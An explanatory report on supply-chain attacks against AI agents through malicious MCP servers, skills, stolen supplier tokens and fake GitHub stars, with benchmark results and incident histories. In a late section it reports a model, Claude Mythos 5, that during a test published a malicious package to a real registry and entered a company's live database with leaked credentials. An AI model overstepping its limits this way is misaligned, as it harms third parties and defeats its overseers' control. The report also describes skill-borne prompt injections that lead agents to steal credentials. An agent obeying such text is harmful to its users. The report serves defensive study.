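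The chance that a tool harms its user is roughly p × r × s. As in the earlier formula, p is the chance that the tool is malicious. The chance that the user's work gives the poisoned text an opportunity to take effect is r, and the chance that the agent then follows it is s. These percentages estimate only s, so they are not rates of harm in ordinary use. In the tests p was 1, because the researchers installed the malicious tool themselves. If one tool in a thousand were malicious and half of those had an opportunity, a success rate of 22.9% would mean harm from about one tool in 8,700. Both assumptions are invented, and the rate of harm changes in proportion to either of them.

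The tests can also underestimate s. Wang, Gao and colleagues note that their attacks were fairly generic and not optimised against a particular defence. A real attacker can keep trying against one popular model until something works.

### Tests of malicious skills

According to *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), an agent reads a short summary of each skill when a session begins, loads the full instructions when a request matches the summary, and runs any scripts the instructions call for. An attacker can put the harmful part in the instructions, in the scripts, or split it between them.

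*AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens after a user has installed such a skill. The researchers gave agents 91 ordinary tasks, such as editing documents or drafting email, each with a malicious skill installed. Ten of these skills came from ClawHub, a large public marketplace for agent skills. The researchers made the other 81 by adding harmful behaviour to popular, harmless skills. Another 50 tasks used harmless skills, to catch agents that appear safe only because they refuse everything. All the agents ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they could do no real damage.

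The researchers ran some models twice, once with a minimal set of tools and once inside a full coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI. The table gives the results for four of the models. "Other" covers runs in which the attack never came up, left no evidence or had an unclear result.

| Model | Setting | Attack succeeded | Agent blocked it | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
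| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Minimal tools | 17 | 30 | 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 33 | 56 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Minimal tools | 43 | 0 | 48 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Codex CLI | 64 | 2 | 25 |
| GLM 5.1 | Minimal tools | 73 | 10 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Minimal tools | 75 | 5 | 11 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 blocked nearly twice as many attacks in Claude Code as it did with minimal tools, but nearly twice as many also succeeded. Among runs where the attack either succeeded or was blocked, it succeeded 36% of the time with minimal tools and 37% in Claude Code. The model seems to have been about equally careful in both settings, but in Claude Code it got far enough into the work to encounter more of the attacks. A low number of successful attacks can therefore mean that an agent is bad at using skills, and better software may expose it to attacks that it previously missed by accident.

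*SkillHarm* (2026) raises the same concern about agents that get better at using skills. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 had the lowest attack success rate of the agents tested, but its rate was considerably higher when counting only the runs in which it used the skill. The agents rarely refused explicitly, and did so even less often when the harm came some time after the step that prepared for it.

Zhuang and colleagues found that agents most often missed attacks that looked like routine setup, such as changing a configuration file or connecting a new service. The agents were better at noticing hidden text and obvious attempts to override their instructions. They often finished the user's task and treated the harmful step as part of it, so the user would have had little reason for suspicion. The researchers chose the 91 tasks to cover 16 kinds of harm fairly evenly and warn that the results do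 not show how common each kind is in public marketplaces.

Other tests of skills have found high attack success rates. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) reports 5,629 completed runs on two coding agents sold to businesses, with success rates ranging from 67.2% for attempts to send data out to 91.2% for attempts to gain a first foothold. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026), attacks using handwritten skills succeeded in 33.3% of runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 66.8% on GPT-5.4. The two models were tested on different selections of skills, so these figures do not show that one is twice as safe as the other. The paper makes no claim about whether published skills are malicious.

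Guo and colleagues built a collection of 3,944 malicious skills for testing detection tools, 3,214 of which they generated themselves. They kept a generated skill only if a real coding agent loaded it in a sandbox and the harmful behaviour then occurred. About 94.5% of the attacks in code passed this check, compared with 75.8% of the attacks in written instructions. Unlike code, which does the same thing whenever it runs, a written instruction works only if the model follows it. The system revised failed skills and tried them again, so these percentages are not success rates against users.

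Another 703 skills in the collection came from public directories and sharing sites and were much less varied. Two accounts had published 81% of them, and 86.3% listed a fake program as a requirement. Guo and colleagues compare this to a phishing email that asks a person to install an urgent update, except that an agent does the installing. Almost none of the skills relied purely on manipulating the model through their instructions. Criminals may not need such attacks while simpler ones work, or people searching for malicious skills may be missing them. The second explanation is plausible, because the best specialised detector found 98.4% of the attacks in code but did far worse on those in instructions.

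### Skills and approval settings

An agent's approval settings determine which actions it may take without asking. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested whether these settings stop malicious skills in 11 open-source agents that can install skills. Their program, TrustProbe, traced routes in each agent's code from a skill's text to sensitive operations such as running a command or opening a file. It then wrote test skills containing a unique marker. A route counted as a vulnerability only if the marker reached the operation and a harmful effect followed.

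TrustProbe found 104 vulnerabilities, with at least one in every agent tested. Of these, 49 let a skill run commands, 27 let it disclose files and 22 let it change them. Every agent ran on the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the results compare the software around the model. A model that refuses more often might have stopped some of the attacks.

They also removed the skills and pasted the same instructions into the user's message. Only 33 of the 104 attacks worked this way. The others generally failed because the agents took a different route or used different inputs, not because they refused. On OpenClaw, a popular personal agent, the number of working attacks fell from 24 to one. OpenClaw's built-in instructions list the installed skills and tell the model to read and follow the matching one, so the model is obeying the software's own instructions when it follows a skill written by a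 stranger.

This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of installing a skill. TrustProbe searched for attacks that worked as skills, and the researchers took the figure of 104 from those successful runs. Agents don't behave the same way every time, so some of these attacks would probably have failed on a second attempt even as skills. A fairer test would have repeated both versions. Even so, the fall from 24 to one in OpenClaw is hard to explain by chance.

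Eight of the agents had adjustable approval settings, which applied to 89 of the vulnerabilities. The researchers chose the strictest settings that still let each agent run without a person present, and 31 of the 89 attacks still worked. In some cases the agent carried out the operation without checking the settings, and in others the settings did not cover that kind of operation.

Harmless skills use many of the same routes, since a skill that formats files, for example, has to open them. The researchers installed 633 published skills on compatible agents, and 25.1% of the 2,963 runs passed through a vulnerable route. Small edits turned 15 of those skills into working attacks, and the publisher of an established skill could make such an edit in an update.

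Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents should track which instructions came from a skill, so that the software can check their origin before a sensitive operation. Some of the agents already consider a skill's origin, but they use it to grant permission rather than to withhold it. OpenClaw, for example, has a setting that makes it trust any program included in an installed skill and run it without asking the user.

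## How have attackers built up a good name for a tool and then used it?

A malicious tool does no harm until somebody installs it, so an attacker has to make it look trustworthy. Since September 2025 criminals have done this with MCP servers and skills, mostly through what Elastic calls reputation seeding, though in one case they took over a product that people already trusted. Most of the evidence comes from companies that sell protection against such attacks. Their descriptions of the malicious code are fairly reliable because others can examine the same files, but their estimates of how many people were affected should be treated more cautiously.

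### A mail tool with fifteen clean versions

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their own software. The code for its MCP server, which lets AI assistants do the same, was on GitHub in September 2025, but Postmark says it had never published the server on npm. npm generally gives an unused name to whoever claims it first, and on September 15 a developer with no connection to the company uploaded a copy of the official code to npm as "postmark-mcp".

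The first 15 versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News dates to September 17, added one line of code that secretly sent the tool's publisher a copy of every email it handled. Koi, a company that sells software for vetting such packages, said the mail at risk included password resets, invoices and confidential documents.

When an agent asked the tool to email a client, the client received the message. The tool made the extra copy in code that the model never read, so the publisher did not need to poison the tool's description, and a more cautious model would have been no safer. The usual approval prompt would have looked correct too.

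Users had reason to trust the package because it had Postmark's name and worked well, since the code was Postmark's. The publisher also seemed respectable. Koi found a GitHub profile under a real name with many legitimate projects, and The Hacker News counted 31 other packages from the same npm account. That record may well have been genuine, and Koi wondered whether an honest developer had run into money trouble or received a tempting offer. The dates make this less likely, because someone who copies a company's tool under the company's name and starts stealing mail two days later probably planned the theft from the start.

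Two days is also much shorter than the usual account implies. Koi described a tool that had become part of developers' daily work, and warned that a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious. Hardly anyone can have relied on postmark-mcp for more than a day or two before the change. Fifteen releases in that time did give it the version number of a mature product, but a publisher can raise a version number without doing anything like the years of useful work Jia Tan put into xz Utils.

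Koi's monitoring software flagged version 1.0.16 because the package had started to behave differently. SC Media reported in *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* that Koi published its findings on a Thursday. The date was almost certainly September 25, because an entry in OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, appeared early on September 26. That entry, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), lists the same version as the first malicious one. The malicious version had therefore gone publicly unreported for about eight days.

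Koi asked the developer for an explanation. The developer didn't reply, but deleted the package from npm. This prevented new installations, but the copies already on users' computers kept forwarding mail. Users had to remove those copies and change any passwords they had sent by email.

### How many people used postmark-mcp?

The Hacker News reported 1,643 total downloads of the package, while Koi reported 1,500 a week, evidently a rounded figure. The two are compatible because the package was online for only about ten days, and one busy week accounts for nearly all of the total. The package wasn't available long enough to have the steady flow implied by Koi's phrase "1,500 downloads every single week".

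The third figure, 300 organisations, is an estimate. Koi assumed that 20% of the weekly downloads were in active use (1,500 × 0.2 = 300) and that each belonged to a different organisation. It also assumed that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day, which gives 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails daily. The company called this a "guestimate" and offered no evidence for these assumptions. If only 2% of the downloads were in use, the figures fall to 30 organisations and 300 to 1,500 emails a day.

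The download counts are a poor measure of the number of victims for other reasons. One organisation may download a package many times, and automated systems that copy or scan npm add downloads without adding users. Some people must have downloaded a clean version in the first two days, though a later update could have replaced it with a malicious one. The number of organisations that lost mail is unlikely to be much above 1,643 and could be far below 300.

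### A false community around a health tool

The publisher of postmark-mcp used a company's name. The criminals behind SmartLoader, a malware operation first identified by researchers in early 2024, copied one engineer's project and apparently created fake supporters for it. They had previously targeted people looking for pirated software. Straiker, which sells security products for AI agents, describes their move to targeting software developers in *SmartLoader Clones Oura Ring MCP to Deploy Supply Chain Attack* (2026). Developers' computers often hold login keys and have access to an employer's systems.

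The original project, written by an OpenAI engineer, is an MCP server that lets an assistant read sleep and other health data from an Oura Ring, a sensor worn on the finger. On GitHub, anyone can copy a public project to their own account. The copy is called a fork, and each project's page shows its number of forks and its contributors. Developers often take these as signs that other people use and maintain the software.

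Straiker reported on February 5, 2026 that an account had published a clean copy of the Oura server about three months earlier, and that four more accounts had forked it. Roughly a month later, another new account published a version containing malware, which listed the earlier accounts as contributors but left out the engineer. The attackers then got this version listed alongside genuine servers in MCP Market, a public directory separate from the official MCP registry.

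The source code on GitHub matched the original, so reading it would not have revealed the malware, which was in the package that users downloaded. The package installed StealC, a program that steals saved passwords, login keys and cryptocurrency wallets. A directory that required proof of where each package came from might have exposed the mismatch between the package and the source code.

Straiker's evidence for the malware is stronger than its evidence that the community was fake. It judged at least five accounts to be fake because they were new, behaved alike and made their changes at about the same time. It also called the engineer's absence from the contributor list a "smoking gun", arguing that an honest copy would credit its author. But GitHub compiles that list from a project's history of changes, so someone who copies the files without the history drops the author by accident. An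 attacker could also have copied a harmless version made by strangers, along with its contributor list, so some of the accounts may belong to real people who had nothing to do with the crime. Either way, visitors to the malicious version saw a misleading list of contributors.

The malicious copy had been online for about two months when Straiker revealed it. Straiker wrote that the campaign had exposed "thousands of developers and end-users" to theft, but did not say how many times the server had been installed. It also did not report that the server had been removed, and OffSeq's *SmartLoader Attack Uses Trojanized Oura MCP Server to Deploy StealC Infostealer*, a summary on a threat-tracking site, described the server as still listed on MCP Market after the disclosure.

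### Cloned skills that turned malicious

Attackers have used the same method on skills. Zenity Labs, a security company's research team, found a campaign on skills.sh, a public registry run by the web-hosting company Vercel. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* (August 7, 2026), the attackers copied existing skills and gave the copies names that users could easily mistake for the originals. The copies were harmless until they had a substantial number of installations. The attackers then added instructions that told agents to collect login keys, cloud passwords and other credentials and send them out.

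This theft worked only if the victim's own agent read the new instructions in one of these skills and followed them. The publisher of postmark-mcp had instead put the theft in code, which ran without the model having to follow any malicious instructions. Some agents may have refused, but the tests of malicious skills described earlier suggest that many would not.

One family of related skills had more than 1.7 million installations. That total covers every skill in the family, so a person who installed five of them on two computers would add ten to it. It may also include installations that people removed before the malicious change, or that the attackers made themselves so the skills would look popular. Zenity could not say how many people had lost credentials. The total is about a thousand times that of postmark-mcp, but the campaign did not necessarily have a thousand times as many victims.

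Zenity also found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills, and hundreds of empty package names that it believes attackers were holding for later use. A reviewer can find nothing wrong with an empty package, and its name could gain trust as it ages in any registry that treats older names as safer.

TechRadar does not say how long the cloned skills stayed harmless or how long the malicious versions were available. Vercel and Microsoft (which owns GitHub) removed the skills that Zenity reported. As with postmark-mcp, people who had already installed a skill had to delete it themselves.

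The problem continued after the removals. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes a campaign that the security firm AIR reported on November 26. Since July, an attacker had been publishing supposedly improved versions of popular skills that installed MopsStealer, a Windows trojan that Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* describes as a password stealer. The attacker used a genuinely signed component of Notepad++, a well-known text editor, to run the trojan, so the skills exploited trust in a software company's signature as well as the popularity of the skills they copied. One of the fake skills was still listed on skills.sh in late November, marked as having passed three security audits.

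On November 26, AIR counted 487 public projects that still carried the malicious files, although the account that first published these skills was gone. Of these projects, 413 (85%) were forks. Forks can make a project look popular, and these also kept the malware available after the original disappeared. Another 20 were real developers' projects that the attacker had altered with a stolen GitHub credential. AIR's count doesn't measure how many computers the malware reached.

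### The Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace

Attackers can avoid having to build trust in a new product by taking over one that users already trust. Cursor, the coding agent that Invariant Labs used in its demonstrations, has a marketplace of editor extensions, including one that adds Anthropic's Claude Code. For about 11 hours on October 29, 2026, users who downloaded certain versions of that extension could receive a malicious copy.

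Cursor's *Security notice*, published the same day, states that Anthropic did not make the altered extension. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, from November 13, explains how the extension got into the marketplace. The attacker obtained an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, a supplier, and used it to copy stored data. A few records contained passwords and other credentials, which gave the attacker access to some of Cursor's internal tools. With another credential found there, the attacker placed the altered extension in the marketplace's cache, which holds copies for download.

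Users trusted Anthropic's name on the extension and Cursor's control of the marketplace. Both names were correct, so checking the publisher's history would not have revealed a problem. The marketplace draws its extensions from a public directory called Open VSX, which never had the malware, so comparing file hashes could have shown that the cached copy was different. Few users would think to compare hashes, but a marketplace can do it automatically.

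The malicious extension sent details of the user's computer to the attacker and tried to set up lasting remote access. Cursor says this would have failed on most machines, because the code contained errors and needed administrator rights it lacked. The extension could still add the attacker's login key and leave other programs running, so uninstalling it was not necessarily enough.

Cursor estimates that at most 5,000 users were exposed, based on who requested the affected versions that day. The code could have run on far fewer computers. Cursor reported one altered version in its first notice and two in a later update. All these figures come from Cursor, which has an interest in showing that the damage was limited, although it also holds the download records and brought in outside forensic experts.

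Cursor itself found the malicious extension, removed it and took the whole marketplace offline. It then checked the other extensions, rebuilt the marketplace and worked with a hosting company to shut down the attacker's server. Cursor last saw the attacker active on November 1 and blocked that attempt. Cursor could do this within hours or days because it controlled the marketplace where people got the extension. No single company controlled every copy of the fake "improved" skills, and hundreds remained online months after the campaign began.

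### AIR's harmless skill

Five months before its report on those skills, AIR published its own skill as an experiment, offering to design a web page after a short interview about the user's brand. The Hacker News (2026) reported that AIR promoted the skill through a popular marketplace and an Instagram advertisement, and that the skill did nothing except collect the user's email address.

The skill took part of its instructions from a web page outside the marketplace. Constantin (2026) explains in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that AIR could rewrite that page at any time, even after a review. The firm says that every scanner it tried marked the skill as safe, and that the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts.

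Hoppe (2026), an outside developer, checked part of this account in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*. Hoppe found AIR's request to add the skill to somebody else's collection, the review of that request, and the skill file in GitHub's public records. The file was still there on September 23, three months after AIR announced the experiment. Hoppe found no malicious code in it and considered it competently written. The instructions would have been reasonable for new software, except that the link for a Google design tool led to a lookalike domain that AIR controlled.

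GitHub's records can confirm that the skill existed and that someone accepted it after a review, but not how many agents opened AIR's page or whose accounts those agents used. The figure of 26,000 is AIR's own claim, as AIR ran the page and was in the best position to count the visits. Even if the figure is accurate, it may represent fewer people, since some may run several agents. AIR also had a commercial reason to publicise a large number. *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million* (Townsend, 2026) describes the product AIR launched that September, which checks skills, plugins and MCP servers for malicious instructions.

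Regardless of the 26,000 figure, the experiment shows that an agent may later use different content from the content someone reviewed. A cautious user of postmark-mcp could have kept out the malicious update by pinning the tool to version 1.0.15. Pinning AIR's skill would have kept only the file unchanged, and the file never had to change because the skill took instructions from an outside page. A reviewer would also have to save a copy of that page and make sure that agents read only the copy, or else reject any skill that takes instructions from a page its publisher can edit.

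The link also exposes anyone who still has the skill to a risk like the one from debian-multimedia.org. If AIR lets the domain lapse, the next owner could write new instructions for their agents.

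## What happens when a supplier that agents rely on is breached?

The attacker who put the malicious Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace started with an access key that Cursor had issued to a supplier. Companies issue many such keys because the software they use needs access to their other systems. An attacker who steals one doesn't need to fake a reputation, since the supplier's good reputation is real and the customer has already approved the access.

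### A chat agent with keys to other companies' data

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors and find sales leads. Many customers of its owner, Salesloft, had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records, and some had also connected it to their email.

Many of these connections used OAuth, a standard that lets one program use an account on another service without knowing the password. An administrator logs in to Salesforce and approves Drift's access. Salesforce then issues Drift an access token, a string of characters that Drift sends with every request. Salesforce checks that the token is valid and covers the request, but it doesn't ask the administrator to log in again. When the access token expires, Drift can use a second token, the refresh token, to get a new one, so the connection may last until somebody cancels it.

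Anyone who copies the tokens can usually make the same requests as Drift. A token thief gains more than the buyer of an expired domain, because the token gives the thief the customer's permission as well as the supplier's reputation.

According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder got into the company's GitHub account in March 2025 and later copied customers' tokens from Drift's cloud systems. From August 8 to 18, the intruder used the tokens to take data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's advisory, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the main aim was to find passwords and keys to other systems.

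CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have lost data. Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers". Both can be true, since Google was counting possible victims and 700 is a small share of Salesforce's customers. A Google analyst told CyberScoop that a single token stolen from Salesloft had given the intruder access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift.

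When one supplier stores tokens for many companies, an attacker can steal them all in a single break-in. Suppose 700 companies each have a 1% chance per year of losing a token. If they store their tokens separately, about seven companies will lose one in a typical year, each through a separate break-in. If one supplier holds all 700 tokens and also has a 1% chance per year of a breach, the long-run average is still seven stolen tokens a year, but one break-in yields all 700. Attackers will put more effort into that supplier, so its risk will probably rise above 1%.

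Each customer's loss depended on which systems it had connected to Drift. Cloudflare (2025), which provides security and network services for websites, used Drift to let visitors contact the company. The intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare found 104 access tokens for its own services in the stolen text, replaced them all, and saw no sign of misuse. A tool for contacting a company doesn't obviously need to read every support case, so a narrower permission might have prevented most of this loss. Elastic (2025), another Drift customer, found that its Salesforce data was untouched but the email connection had exposed one account.

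Salesloft issued its first alert on August 19, eleven days after the thefts began and about five months after the first intrusion. The next day it worked with Salesforce to cancel all of Drift's Salesforce tokens, which stopped the thefts there. Cloudflare did not learn it was affected until August 23. Salesloft initially said the incident affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce, but on August 28 Google confirmed that the intruder had also stolen email tokens. Google advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised. Salesloft took Drift offline on September 5 and restored it on September 16, after replacing credentials and tightening access. Customers who had connected Drift to other services with their own keys had to cancel those keys themselves.

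Checking the supplier's name would not have stopped the thief, because the requests carried tokens that Salesforce had issued to Drift. But Salesloft said genuine Drift traffic came only from a known list of IP addresses, so a customer who had restricted the token to those addresses would probably have blocked the thief.

None of these companies describes the intruder manipulating the chat agent's model. The same theft would have worked against an ordinary contact form with the same tokens. But agents are more useful when they can reach more of a customer's systems, so their suppliers hold more tokens that an intruder could steal.

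### Stolen rights to publish

A thief can do more damage with a key that lets them publish software under the supplier's name. LiteLLM is a free library that lets a program use language models from many companies through one interface. Trend Micro counted about 3.4 million downloads of it in one day. Many people who have LiteLLM never chose it, because agent frameworks and MCP servers can install it as one of their components. It often runs on computers that hold keys to model accounts and cloud services.

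On March 24, 2026, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM that stole such keys. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, trace the breach to Trivy, an already compromised security scanner used in LiteLLM's release process. Trivy ran in the same environment as the rest of that process, where it could read long-lived keys for publishing new versions. PyPI, the public directory of Python packages, traces malicious versions of another package, telnyx, to the same origin in its *Incident Report* (2026).

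Datadog Security Labs points out that these were the real projects rather than lookalikes. A user who checked LiteLLM's name, owner, history and download count would have found nothing wrong. Asking the maintainer might not have helped either. FutureSearch (2026), which first reported the malware to PyPI, saw the owner's account close a public warning on GitHub while hundreds of bots spammed the discussion. It concluded that the attackers had very likely taken over the maintainer's accounts.

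The discovery involved luck, as it had with xz Utils. A bug made the malware start copies of itself until the computer crashed, and Trend Micro thinks a better-written version would have gone unnoticed.

Sources disagree on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says about 40 minutes, but an alert from NHS Digital (2026), part of England's health service, puts the upload at 10:39 UTC and PyPI's quarantine at 13:38, almost three hours later. *LiteLLM Compromised in 46 Minutes*, a post on Shi's AI Notebook (2026), reports 46,996 downloads. The blog is a weak source, but its number is plausible because Trend Micro's daily figure implies about 109,000 downloads of all versions in 46 minutes. If the malicious versions had been downloaded at the blog's rate for three hours, the total would have exceeded 180,000.

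Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce training data for AI developers, told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected, though it had an obvious interest in presenting its breach as common. The SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) called Mercor the first organisation to publicly acknowledge being a victim, and reported an extortion group's claim to have taken about four terabytes of its data, including passports and video interviews. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), sent to its experts in June, describes LiteLLM as a "code scanning tool". That description fits Trivy better, so Mercor seems to have confused the two suppliers.

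LiteLLM worked with PyPI to delete the two versions, replaced its keys and paused releases for several days. It also began separating security scans from publishing and moving to short-lived credentials. People who used its official image were unaffected because it pins the versions of its components. The malware was ordinary code that ran without a model, so agents mattered mainly because they had made LiteLLM so widely used.

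### Agents as part of the attack

Nx is a set of tools for building software, installed about six million times a week. The company's account, *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), reports that on August 26, 2025, attackers stole Nx's npm publishing key and released malicious versions. Developers had let Nx run code on their computers at installation, so the malware could search their files for passwords and keys. CNCF TAG Security's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack Leading to Credentials Leak* reports that the stolen data ended up in more than 1,400 public GitHub repositories.

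The malware also tried to use AI tools already on the victim's computer, including Claude and Gemini, as confused deputies. Strumpflohner doesn't say how often this worked, and the malware could search without help, so it is unclear whether the agents increased the damage.

StepSecurity (2025) reports that a user warned the Nx team about two hours after the first malicious release. The malicious packages stayed up for about four hours in total. They lacked the provenance records that genuine releases carried, but npm still accepted them. Nx has since stopped using long-lived publishing keys and now requires a person to approve every release.

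An attacker tried to turn the agent in Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS), against its users. The assistant's extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor, had nearly one million installations. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) says that an access token with overly broad permissions let someone add malicious code to the project, and that the code then went out automatically in an official release. TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* (2025) dates the change to July 13, 2025, and the release to July 17, and describes the addition as data-wiping code that included a prompt.

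AWS found that a syntax error had stopped the code from running, so it harmed no customers. The hacker said the defect was deliberate and meant as a warning, SC Media reported. After outside researchers alerted it, AWS replaced the token, withdrew the bad version and issued a clean one. It published its notice six days after the bad version was released. If the code had worked, the agent could have been much more dangerous than a passive program, because users install a coding assistant to change things on their computers.

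An agent played a larger part in the breach of Cline, another coding assistant. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that in December 2025 the company began having an agent running on Claude sort problem reports on GitHub. Anyone could submit a report, and the agent could run commands while reading it. An attacker could therefore use a prompt injection in a report to try to reach the keys that Cline used to publish its software.

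Adnan Khan, a security researcher, told Cline about this on January 1, 2026. The company did nothing until Khan published the finding 39 days later, then removed the agent within half an hour. It also tried to cancel its publishing keys, but deleted the wrong npm key. The page it used to check showed no active keys because it did not list the exposed one. On February 17, somebody used the exposed key to publish a version of Cline that also installed the personal agent OpenClaw.

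The altered version was available for about eight hours. StepSecurity estimated roughly 4,000 downloads, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026). The attacker used people's trust in Cline's updates to install a second agent, OpenClaw, on their systems. Cline says that OpenClaw is legitimate software and poses no security risk. It is legitimate, but the skill attacks described earlier show that it does carry risk.

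Cline's agent made matters worse, since by the company's account the key would not otherwise have been exposed. Human mistakes then kept the key usable. Cline has stopped using agents to sort reports, replaced its permanent npm keys with temporary ones, and now tests whether a cancelled key still works.

### An agent that published the malware itself

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed a case with no human attacker. Claude Mythos 5 was taking a security test in which it had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake left the connection open. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, using the unclaimed name of a package that the fictional company instructed its staff to install.

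Fifteen real systems installed the package before PyPI removed it about an hour later. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that routinely examine new packages. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. Anthropic learned of this only when it reviewed old test records in late July, after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident.

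Anthropic first called the incident closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's values, because the model had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. In September, Anthropic revised that view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It still blamed the open connection, but also found two faults in the model. One was "biased reasoning", meaning the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. The other was "recklessness", a willingness to risk harm to complete a task. Anthropic also acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on the model's statements.

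To test the model's reasoning, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the record. The copies classified 79% of these results as signs of a real system, while the model had clearly labelled only about 1% that way during the incident. Anthropic then replayed the point just before the model committed to publishing the package, adding evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with publishing about as often as before, in roughly 45% of replays.

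Telling the model directly that the system was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it. A reminder of which systems were off limits made it stop 90% of the time when given immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when given three turns earlier. These results support Anthropic's revised view better than its first one. If an honest mistake had been the whole explanation, stronger evidence should have changed the model's actions as well as its words.

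Anthropic could not find a single cause in the model's training. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models always began by correctly identifying the setting as simulated, so they could behave differently on the real internet. Anthropic has a stake in how people judge its models, but it published the record of the Mythos 5 run and engaged METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to investigate.

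The model caused this incident, but as in the other breaches, a standing credential widened the damage. The security company's scanner ran packages from strangers while holding a working key to a live database. LiteLLM's release system ran Trivy with access to the publishing keys. Neither scanner needed those keys to examine software.

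## Can agents go by download counts, stars and praise?

Nx and LiteLLM had earned their popularity before attackers misused it, but the owner of a new project can buy the appearance of popularity. Anyone with a GitHub account can star a project to show approval or bookmark it, and many developers consider star counts when choosing software. GitHub's rules forbid selling stars, trading them or rewarding people for them, but sellers offer them in batches, usually of 50 or 100, some developers star one another's projects through exchange groups, and at least one company has offered gifts for stars.

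### Six million suspected fake stars

*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched public records of GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024, which contain 326 million stars. A paid star looks the same as any other, so the paper's program, StarScout, checks for odd behaviour by the accounts that give stars.

An account looks suspicious if it stars a single project, does almost nothing else and goes quiet. This suggests a throwaway account, though it also fits someone who signed up to star a friend's project and then lost interest. A group of accounts looks suspicious if they repeatedly star the same projects at about the same time, as they would if one seller controlled them and had promised to deliver the stars by a certain date. To find such groups, StarScout used an algorithm that Facebook has also used to find fake likes. It searched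 for groups of at least 50 accounts and ten projects in which each project received stars from at least 25 of the accounts within 30 days.

Together, the two patterns matched about six million stars on 26,254 projects. Some of these projects probably hadn't bought any stars, because sellers' accounts seem to star famous projects to look normal. The researchers therefore kept only projects where suspected fakes made up more than 10% of all stars and, in at least one month, numbered more than 50 and made up over half of that month's stars. This left 18,617 projects, about 301,000 accounts and 3.81 million stars. The 3.81 million figure is a better estimate of how many stars people obtained to promote projects.

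Only GitHub has the private data, such as IP addresses, that could settle individual cases, but two checks suggest that StarScout is mostly accurate. It detected 81% of the projects and 76% of the accounts in a known malware campaign. By January 2025, 90% of the projects it had flagged no longer existed, compared with 5% of a random sample of projects with at least 50 stars. The second check is indirect because GitHub may have deleted many of the flagged projects for spreading malware rather than for their stars.

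Those deletions also make the link to malware harder to measure, since nobody can now inspect most of the projects. Many of the deleted projects had names that promised pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and similar projects still online contained malware, so He and colleagues infer that most of the deleted ones were probably malicious too. They also examined a random sample of 299 surviving projects, leaving out any that had reached GitHub's trending page or had packages in public directories. Of these, 31% were spam or tried to trick people into downloading suspicious files. Among the survivors that looked legitimate, AI projects, including academic code and start-up products, were the largest group.

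Suspected fake stars made up no more than about 1% of all stars in any month. But they were concentrated on relatively few projects, and in July 2024 nearly 17% of the projects that gained at least 50 stars had a fake-star campaign. Only 229 of the flagged projects were linked to packages in directories such as npm and PyPI, where an agent would normally get software, and about 70% of those packages had no other package depending on them.

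Fake stars did little to attract genuine interest. A 1% increase in a project's fake stars was associated with a 0.07% increase in real stars the next month and 0.03% the month after. A 1% increase in real stars was associated with further increases of 0.36% and 0.15% over the same two months. After that, projects with more fake stars gained slightly fewer real ones. These are correlations, and a careless owner might both buy stars and neglect the software, but the researchers reasonably advise honest developers not to bother buying stars.

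Criminals have less reason to follow that advice. About 84% of the flagged projects were active for less than ten days, so most ended before any long-term penalty could matter. The study also measured success in real stars, but criminals need downloads, and someone who downloads a fake game cheat has no reason to star it.

### Two demonstrations on ClawHub

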